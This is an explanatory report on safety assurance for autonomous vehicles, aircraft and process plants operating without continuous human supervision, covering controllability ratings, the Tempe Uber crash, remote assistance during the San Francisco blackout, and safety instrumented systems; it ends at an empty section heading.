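# Safety assurance for autonomous systems that operate without continuous human supervision or complete information

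## What has to be assured when no one is watching continuously?

Safety assurance means justifying, with argument and evidence, the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have done this for decades for chemical plants, aircraft, railways and cars, and for most of that time they could assume that someone nearby would notice trouble and act. Autonomous systems weaken or remove that assumption because they make decisions that affect safety without direct human control at that moment. For example, a driverless taxi chooses when to turn across traffic, and an uncrewed aircraft flies home by itself after its radio link fails.

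*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, instead prefer "automation", because "autonomy" can suggest a system that changes its own goals, and they think no such system should do safety-related work in open, changing surroundings.

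### Safety, risk and the assurance case

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". This engineering definition is weaker than the everyday one, in which a safe thing cannot hurt anybody. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on their society's current values. Some risk therefore always remains, and a society can stop calling a machine safe even if the machine hasn't changed.

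The same guide defines a hazard as any potential source of harm. For control systems, it is more useful to define a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions of its environment. A car that drifts out of its lane is in a hazardous state whether or not there is a lorry in the next lane. A collision also depends on the lorry, which the car's designers cannot control, so they work on the drift.

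An assurance case, or safety case, sets out why people should believe that the designers have done enough. Hawkins and colleagues describe it as a structured argument, with a body of evidence behind it, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Take an invented delivery robot that has to cross a road:

- Claim: the robot crosses the road at an acceptable risk of collision.
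- Context: it crosses one street, in daylight, where cars travel at up to 50 km/h.
- Argument: it needs six seconds to cross, a car covers 83 metres in that time, and it sets off only when it detects no car within 100 metres.
- Evidence: in 500 trials on that street its sensors detected every approaching car at 100 metres or more.

A sceptic can now challenge a specific line of the argument. A car at 80 km/h covers 133 metres in six seconds, so one speeding driver is enough to invalidate the argument even if the sensors work perfectly. The possibility of a parked van hiding the road would also undermine the evidence, unless some trials included one. If an attendant walks beside the robot with a stop button, the developer can cite her in answer to both objections. Without her, the developer has to answer them through the robot's design or narrow the claim.

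### Four degrees of supervision

How much a person adds to safety depends on what they are doing when something goes wrong. The driver of an ordinary car controls the steering and brakes the whole time, and often feels a fault through the wheel or pedal before a warning light comes on.

When a driver-assistance system steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, the driver still has to watch the road throughout and take over at once, without any prompt, if the system steers badly or switches itself off. The engineering association SAE International classes such systems as Level 2 on its scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere).

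A robotaxi has no one at the wheel, but its software can request help from a remote agent when it meets a scene it cannot resolve. The agent replies with advice or a confirmation, a service the industry calls remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43. Agents do not try to watch all of these cars at once, which would be impossible. They support the software without directly controlling the vehicle, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). After questioning seven operators, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that a fully driverless car needs far more rigorous safeguards around this help than a car with a safety driver on board.

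No one can supervise a deep-space probe in real time. A radio signal between Earth and Jupiter takes more than half an hour each way, so engineers learn of a fault too late to intervene usefully.

A chemical plant at night can belong to more than one category, depending on how it is staffed. If a shift follows the readings in the control room, it monitors the plant much as a driver monitors a Level 2 car, but with better support. Employers commonly use second operators, supervisor visits and regular reports to keep control-room operators alert, as Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) point out in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*. The lone driver of a private car has none of these. If the owner sends the shift home and leaves one engineer on call by telephone, the plant belongs in the same category as the robotaxi.

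The degree of supervision can also change during a single trip. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), a draft technical specification, gives the example of a person in the driver's seat of a car that drives itself only on motorways. She is a driver until the car reaches the motorway, a passenger on it, and a driver again before the exit. The draft uses the term "fallback-ready user" for someone who need not watch the road but must respond to a Level 3 system's request to take over. This role falls between monitoring and being on call. An assurance case that refers only to "the operator" can leave it unclear which of these roles is meant.

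The biggest change comes between monitoring and being on call, because the machine then has to notice trouble instead of the person. A person monitoring a car can see that it is heading for a barrier even if its software has detected nothing unusual, but a person on call learns of the barrier only if the software alerts them. Burton and McDermid call the worst case ontological uncertainty, where the system's model of the world leaves out something relevant entirely, so nothing in the system signals a problem. They conclude that only measures outside the system can resolve it. A person watching is such a measure, but a person on call is not, because the system will not alert them.

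### The person as last safeguard

Standards writers prefer inherently safe design to human watchfulness. *Safety aspects* puts such design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because a property of the design tends to stay effective, while guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may ignore instructions. The guide does list supervision among the measures that reduce risk. Human intervention is also a less visible part of the probability of harm, which the guide splits into exposure to a hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. That last possibility very often depends on someone reacting quickly.

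Suppose that a steering fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving and that an attentive driver recovers from 99 such faults in 100. The fault then causes harm about once in a million hours. With no driver or substitute, it causes harm once in 10,000 hours. To restore the old level of risk, the manufacturer must make the fault a hundred times rarer or build something into the vehicle that recovers as reliably as the driver did.

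The safety rating of electric power steering can depend on having a driver. An electric motor adds force to the driver's own, and if the motor fails, the steering column still links the steering wheel to the road wheels. Brewer and colleagues, who worked for the US road safety regulator, therefore gave a sudden loss of steering assistance only a moderate rating, since the driver could still steer by hand. That rating may no longer hold when a lane-keeping computer steers through the same motor, even if the motor is just as reliable, because its failure can leave the computer with no means of steering.

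### Controllability in ISO 26262

The car industry makes this dependence explicit. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, or safety from the effects of faults in their electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who apply it list the hazards that a fault could cause and rate each one for severity, exposure and controllability in each driving situation. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E1 to E4, according to how likely the car is to be in that situation. Controllability runs from C1 (simply controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Each scale also has a zero class for cases too mild or too improbable to matter.

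The three marks together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must design and test. The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the class numbers produces the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. A fault that could kill (S3) in a common situation (E4) therefore needs level B if a driver can simply correct it (C1) and level D if nobody can (C3). Each step of controllability changes the level by one grade, as does each step of severity.

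Brewer and colleagues analyzed a lane-centering system, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. They rated five hazards at each level of automation, and they split Level 2 by whether the driver was paying attention. They treated inattention as misuse that a manufacturer should foresee. An unexpected shutdown of the system rated B with an attentive driver and D with an inattentive one, and it stayed at D for Levels 3, 4 and 5. Three other hazards followed the same pattern. The fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, rated D throughout, even with an attentive driver. On this analysis, the supervision that counts is what the driver actually does, not what the owner's manual requires.

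For Levels 4 and 5 the team found no clear guidance in the standard and assumed C3 everywhere. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) had already met this difficulty when it applied ISO 26262 to a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway. It traced "exceptionally high demands" on the design to the missing human supervision. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, write that analysts must still either assume the worst case or depart from the standard by rating the risk some other way. They object that the worst case penalises suppliers whose parts have nothing to do with automation, because a part that does the same job and fails in the same ways must meet a stricter grade once it is fitted to a driverless car. This burden is real, but it exists because the same fault can do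 more damage when nobody is there to make up for it, as the power-steering motor shows.

Controllability still applies to some extent when a vehicle has no driver. The definition in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, reproduced in CCAM Taxonomy's *Controllability* (2025), refers to "the timely reactions of the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle. A pedestrian jumping out of the way would therefore count, but such reactions are weak support for a safety claim about a car at motorway speed. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) try to make controllability more meaningful by measuring how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do next.

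Their larger proposal is to assess the vehicle's own fallback in place of the driver. A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer continue its task safely. It aims to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state of lower risk, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. Shinde and colleagues would grade how reliably the vehicle gets there before a fault turns into a hazardous event, on a scale from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no achievable fallback). They would also compare the grade that the design promises with the grade that tests support in a particular setting. The two can differ because, for example, a car with every redundant part it needs to pull over may be unable to do so when parked vehicles block the shoulder. If the evidence falls two grades short of the promise, they would treat the claim as invalid for that setting until the developer changes the design or restricts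 where the car may drive. This approach is better than a blanket C3, which gives the same rating to a car with an excellent fallback and a car with none. However, its thresholds still need calibration for each type of vehicle and setting, and three of its six authors work for the driverless-truck developer Torc Robotics.

A revision of the hazard-analysis part of ISO 26262 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Omnex, lists the new edition as expected in the second quarter of 2028.

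Even a perfect replacement for the controllability mark would cover only part of what drivers do, because ISO 26262 deals with faults. Drivers also cope when every component works as designed but the design is not good enough for the scene, for instance when low sun blinds a camera. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these shortcomings. Under it, developers search for the conditions that expose them and then argue that few dangerous conditions remain undiscovered. Burton and McDermid criticise the standard for offering no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for "few".

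### Supervision, information and coordination

An assurance case therefore has to make up for more than the absent driver. A system loses supervision when nobody can notice its mistakes and correct them in time. It loses information when its readings are missing, wrong, or consistent with more than one state of the world. Coordination fails when machines, or a machine and a person, each act reasonably on what they know but their actions do not fit together. The table gives an example of each loss in each field.

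| | Industrial control | Aviation | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A tank alarm sounds while the only operator is away from the panel. | An uncrewed aircraft loses the radio link to its pilot. | The person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car has stopped watching the road. |
| Information | A stuck gauge shows a tank half full while it overflows. | Ice blocks the airspeed probes and the readings disagree. | Roadworks have shifted the lanes, and the stored map shows the old ones. |
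| Coordination | One unit shuts down, and the unit upstream keeps pumping into it. | Two aircraft on converging courses stop receiving each other's position. | A lorry in a convoy brakes, and its warning never reaches the lorry behind. |

A remedy for one loss may do nothing for another. A pilot on board restores supervision, but iced-up probes mislead the pilot as readily as the autopilot. Better sensors would not tell the second lorry what the first is about to do. Burton and McDermid describe coordination failures in which a driver and an automated car make conflicting decisions because their pictures of the surroundings are incomplete or do not match. This can happen even when every component works, so an analysis that examines the parts one by one can miss it. The York guidance of Hawkins and colleagues covers a single autonomous system and its interactions with others, but not the additional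 problems of several systems that collaborate, so the operator of a cooperating fleet has to make a separate safety argument for those problems.

Autonomous systems also lose supervision and information together. When an uncrewed aircraft's link fails, the pilot can no longer command it, and the aircraft stops receiving weather and traffic information from the ground station. On the road, cones and temporary signs can contradict both the painted lines and the map, and a remote agent can help only if the car detects the contradiction and requests help. In November 2026, Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

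## Can a person on call count as a safety barrier?

A safety barrier is anything that can interrupt the sequence of events between a hazard and harm, such as the relief valve on a boiler. Companies that run autonomous systems often want to count a person on call as one. If an assessor objects that a robotaxi's software will sometimes be unable to determine what to do, the company can answer that it will contact the person on call. How much protection this provides depends on what that person can do in the time available.

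In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think the human operator is unreliable, but leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to take over when the machine fails, which is when the job needs the most skill, and skill fades without practice. Attention fades much faster, and Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

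A person on call does not have to keep watch, because the system summons them when it needs help. But the system must raise the request in time, someone must be free to take it, that person must understand the situation and have the authority to act, and the communication link must work. If each of these five conditions held independently 95 times in 100, all five would hold together only about 77 times in 100. An attentive driver might recover from 99 faults in 100. For a person on call to match that rate, each condition would have to hold about 998 times in 1,000. Even this calculation is optimistic if one event can cause several conditions to fail at once. Process-plant engineers face the same problem when they claim credit for an operator's response to an alarm.

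### Five problems with handing over control

Hawkins and colleagues list five problems with handing control to a person: time, monitoring, competency, unsafe override and authority. For the time problem, they cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's position in its lane after taking over. At 100 km/h, a car covers almost a kilometre in that time. Drivers can grab the wheel much sooner, but they need to work out what is happening around them before they can steer well.

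Monitoring is dull, and people who rarely have to intervene often miss the moment when they should. The information they need may also arrive late, especially if they are away from the system. Their skills suffer because handovers are rare and tend to happen in unusual conditions. Airline pilots keep their skills current through formal checks, but Hawkins and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect that of everyone who supervises an autonomous system.

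An unsafe override happens when the person mistakes safe behaviour for a fault, takes control and makes matters worse. Authority becomes a problem when it is unclear who is in charge, because the person and the machine can then each act as if the other will not.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A designer can shorten the handover by having the person watch all the time, but people are bad at constant monitoring. Giving the person the final say lets them correct the machine's mistakes, but also lets them overrule it when it is right.

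### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene. The US accident investigators' report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), gives this timeline from the car's data.

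| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately travelling along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
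| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer around; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; plan to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the suppression began. When the suppression ended, the software would brake hard only if the braking it was allowed to use could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually, and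 Uber relied on the operator to do anything more.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken control within 3 seconds when the system warned her that it was disengaging, but the warning before the crash came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

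The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. The board wrote that "humans are very poor at this task", meaning watching automation for failures. They get worse at it as failures become rarer, and Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

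Uber had removed other barriers. About five months earlier it had cut the crew from two operators to one, and its supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage of operators. It switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

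When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, left Volvo's braking on and installed a camera that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. These changes strengthen continuous supervision, which a driverless service lacks. A remote agent could not have replaced that supervision in Tempe, because the software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. A person on call can therefore count as a barrier only against problems that the system detects and that can safely wait for a response.

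### A sleeping pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. The sleeping pilot would be on call, fully qualified and a few steps from the controls, and so much better placed than a remote agent. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), using literature reviews, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. It concluded that a level of safety equivalent to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated".

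One obstacle is that a pilot who has fallen ill may be unable to wake the other. In one simulation study, a colleague in the next seat took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that matched a human colleague, who can notice sweating or a strange input and ask about it. During cruise, the pilot may make no inputs for a long time, so software that looks for illogical inputs would have nothing to detect.

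Sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, is another obstacle. Earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. The project's simulator trial found no effect on crew performance, but it had few participants. Existing European guidance lets a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by a 20-minute recovery period away from the controls. The proposed solo periods are much longer, at 120 to 150 minutes. In the simulator, most participants had difficulty keeping to the recovery period when something went wrong. Several called a fixed wait artificial and thought it especially unrealistic for a captain to stay out of the decisions.

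The researchers also found nothing that could fully replace two pilots checking each other's work. Even toilet breaks are a problem, since healthy pilots take one every two hours or so. A pilot who cannot wait may have to hand over to someone who is still half asleep.

The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned support systems, so nobody could estimate how well those would work. The conclusion is therefore weaker than a finding that solo cruise flight is unsafe, but the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to remove the second pilot. EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpit designs and turned its rulemaking towards "smart cockpit" technology, including monitors for alertness and incapacitation. It wants evidence from normal two-pilot flights that this technology works before the second pilot is removed.

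### How remote assistance works

Robotaxi companies have already removed the driver and rely on remote agents who wait for requests from the software. Waymo's software can also reject the agents' suggestions, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Letting the software reject an agent's advice protects passengers from the agent's mistakes, but software that is confident and wrong may also reject correct advice. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this, citing a recent NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car. The office also found that delays on the link between car and agent varied, and that each company sets its own limit for a safe delay.

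Authority can also be split within a company. Waymo has remote assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, but only a separate US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. An agent who understands why a car is blocking a street may therefore have to pass the problem to that team.

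### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no power at one point. The failure also took down mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car stayed where it was until the agent replied.

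Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals. Its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

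The city's emergency services described the same evening in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a burning building.

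The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the Saturday before. Its agencies admit they cannot cleanly separate the cars' effect from the blackout's. Still, most reports came in between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service did not clear the cars that were already stuck. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if they handle each car's request separately.

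Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation is compatible with his. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The checks had become a bottleneck as the fleet grew.

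### Average load and sudden surges

An invented example shows how this can happen to a company that seems to have plenty of staff. Suppose the company has 10 agents and 800 cars, each car asks for help once every five hours on average, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The company receives 160 requests an hour and its agents can clear 1,200, so they are busy only 13% of the time. If cars get into difficulty independently, the chance that all 10 agents are busy when a request arrives is less than two in a million, according to the standard formula for telephone queues.

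Then a blackout raises the rate to 6 requests per car per hour. Requests now arrive at 4,800 an hour, the agents still clear 1,200, and the backlog starts to grow by 60 requests a minute. The growth soon slows, because waiting cars don't send new requests. The backlog settles at 600 cars, when the 200 still driving make 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the agents can handle. Each car then waits half an hour for an answer that takes an agent 30 seconds.

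Neither the average load nor the two-in-a-million figure, which was correct for an ordinary day, indicated that this could happen, because both depend on cars getting into trouble separately. A blackout is a common-cause failure, a single event that affects many vehicles or defeats several safeguards at once. The San Francisco blackout made almost every condition for successful help harder to meet. It multiplied the requests, disrupted the phone networks, and cut the power at Waymo's facilities, which led the company to begin recalling cars at about 3 pm. An assurance case that counts on remote staff should therefore state the largest surge in requests it allows for and show how long cars would wait during it.

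The company in the example could keep up by having 40 agents ready, although an ordinary day has less than two agents' worth of work. It could also keep each car below 1.5 requests an hour. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. A Waymo manager told city supervisors that during a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

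This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check, so the claim that a car crosses a dark junction safely now has to rest on the software alone. The 7,000 crossings in December are useful evidence, but an agent had presumably confirmed some of them. The changes also apply only to dark signals. An earthquake could create other situations that the cars can't handle and for which nobody has prepared an instruction. How safely the cars can wait would then depend on whether stopping in traffic is an acceptable fallback.

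### Rules for remote staff

California has since tightened its rules. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The regulations, adopted in April 2026 and phased in over several months, also set training and licensing standards for remote staff. Permit applicants must prepare a structured safety case that covers their operations as well as the vehicle. The state law behind the emergency provisions, California Legislature's *CA AB1777*, required a dedicated emergency phone line and a two-way voice link in every car by 1 July 2026.

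A 30-second limit on answering calls would have spared the dispatcher 53 minutes on the phone, but it applies to calls from emergency officials, not to the cars' own requests for help, which backed up in December. A prompt answer also does not guarantee that the car will move. According to KQED, San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle, and firefighters then have to do it themselves.

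San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, asked the state to go further by requiring emergency plans that grow with the fleet and having companies test them in exercises with the city. In a Reuters report, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Koopman and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, similarly proposed requiring extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size. To get them, a company would have to show that it can handle a large-scale failure. Linking requirements to fleet size makes sense because doubling the fleet doubles the surge in requests for help during a citywide blackout. California's motor vehicle department can now limit fleet size when public safety requires it.

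Outsiders still lack the figures to check whether a company has enough remote staff. Waymo told the supervisors in March 2026 that it adjusts staffing to demand, but it could not say how many people it had added to handle surges. Axios reported that none of the seven companies that answered the senator disclosed how often remote staff step in. Without that rate and its peak, outsiders cannot work out how long a car would wait for help.

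## How do industrial plants stay safe without depending on an operator?

Designers of refineries and chemical plants try not to make safety depend on the operators. They give each plant two systems. The basic process control system adjusts valves and pumps to keep temperatures, pressures and levels where they should be. The safety instrumented system acts only when a reading passes a fixed limit. It then overrides the control system and brings the plant to a safe state, usually by cutting off energy or flow, to remove the hazard or hold it in check. Engineers call this a trip. Kenexis' *SIS Engineering Handbook* (2018), a consultancy's guide, groups these systems with relief valves and emergency isolation valves as physical devices that detect an out-of-control process and act on it.

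The two systems have to be separate because a fault in the control system often causes the emergency. The Buncefield oil depot, north of London, lacked effective separation. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol. At 3:05 am the tank's gauge stuck while the level kept rising, so the control-room screen showed nothing wrong. The high-level alarm relied on the same gauge, so it did not sound. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have stopped the flow, but its test lever lacked the padlock that would have held it in the working position. The tank overflowed, and at 6:01 am the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

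The operator and the alarm had both depended on one gauge, and nobody had noticed that the switch was out of action. According to Chambers, Wilday and Turner's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (2009), the official investigators recommended that a high-integrity system prevent such overflows and that the industry agree on a method for deciding how reliable each system must be. The industry and its regulators later produced *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which has an appendix on automatic overfill protection and another, more than 40 pages long, on that method.

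### A trip, step by step

Take an invented vessel that normally runs at 8 bar and could burst at 15. If the valve that controls its feed sticks open, the pressure climbs and the trip works as follows:

1. A pressure sensor that serves only the safety system sends out a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, which rises with the pressure.
2. A logic solver, a small computer with a simple and rarely changed program, compares the reading with a limit of 12 bar several times a second.
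3. Above 12 bar, the logic solver cuts the electricity to a solenoid, a small magnetic valve.
4. The solenoid releases the compressed air that was holding a large shut-off valve open.
5. A spring closes the shut-off valve and the feed stops. The valve stays shut until someone has found the cause and resets it by hand.

All this takes a few seconds, and nobody has to notice, understand or decide anything. Engineers can decide the response in advance because one measurable quantity, the pressure, reliably indicates the danger. A robotaxi has no single measurement that reliably indicates when a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

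Electricity and air pressure hold the valve open against a spring. If a wire is cut, the power supply fails or an air line bursts, the spring closes the valve without a command from the computer. The sensor's minimum signal is 4 milliamps, so the logic solver can distinguish low pressure from a broken sensor wire, which gives zero current, and treat the broken wire as a fault.

This kind of design, called fail-safe, makes many failures harmless without anyone having to diagnose them. But it doesn't protect against a valve that has rusted open or a sensor stuck at a plausible reading such as 8 bar, and it works only if stopping the feed is safe.

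### Missed trips and false trips

A safety system can fail to trip when it should, or trip when nothing is wrong. A false trip can stop production for a day, and restarting a plant is also risky. Frequent false trips may tempt staff to bypass the system. Uber suppressed braking for one second for the same reason, to avoid responding to false alarms.

Engineers balance the two errors by fitting several sensors and taking a vote among their readings. Suppose each sensor misses 1 real emergency in 100 and gives a false high reading once in 10 years, and staff replace a sensor within a day of a false reading. If the sensors fail independently, the common arrangements compare as follows.

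| Arrangement | What causes a trip | Real emergencies missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | Its reading is high | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
| One out of two | Either reading is high | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 5 years |
| Two out of two | Both readings are high | 2 in 100 | Once in about 18,000 years |
| Two out of three | Any two readings are high | 3 in 10,000 | Once in about 6,000 years |

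Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it greatly reduces both errors. Staff can also take one sensor out for repair without shutting down the plant or leaving it unprotected.

The longest of these intervals is unrealistic because sensors on the same vessel share pipes, suppliers and maintenance crews. If 5% of sensor failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a technician calibrating each of them wrongly, these shared causes alone make the system miss 5 emergencies in 10,000, more than all the independent failures together. A fourth sensor of the same make, calibrated by the same technician, would hardly help.

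### Proof tests

A safety valve may stay open for years, so a fault that would stop it from closing can go unnoticed until an emergency. Inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive look for regular checks that reveal such faults, according to HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*. In a full check, or proof test, staff simulate high pressure at the sensor and confirm that the valve closes.

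A safety device is more likely to fail when needed if it is tested less often. A hidden fault can arise at any time between tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval. If λ is the yearly rate of hidden faults and T is the interval in years, the average probability that the device fails when needed is about λT/2. For a valve that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, yearly tests give 0.02 × 1/2, or 1 failure in 100 demands. With a test every five years, the same valve fails on about 1 demand in 20.

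The formula assumes that the test finds every fault and leaves the device working. At Buncefield, a lever provided for testing left the switch inoperable.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how reliably they must work. The measure of reliability depends on how often the function has to act. IEC 61511 applies the same levels to process plants. The current set of IEC 61511, IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), still contains the 2016 edition of its main part, with a 2017 amendment.

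| Level | Probability of failure on demand, if needed no more than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The pressure trip belongs in the middle column because years may pass before an emergency requires it, while a driverless train's speed control belongs in the right-hand column because it works all the time. On the Copenhagen Metro, the functions that set speed limits and keep trains off conflicting routes are SIL 4, and door control is SIL 3, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways.

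A SIL applies to a complete safety function, so a "SIL 3 sensor" connected to a poor valve does not make a SIL 3 trip. Meeting a SIL also requires more than low hardware failure rates. Engineers can estimate how quickly hardware wears out, but a mistake in a specification or program is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, states that the probability of such systematic failures cannot in general be calculated. It still allows a company that has met all the requirements for design, checking and testing to claim the target figure. So for software, a SIL reflects how carefully people worked, on the assumption that careful work leaves few dangerous mistakes.

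### What the operator is worth

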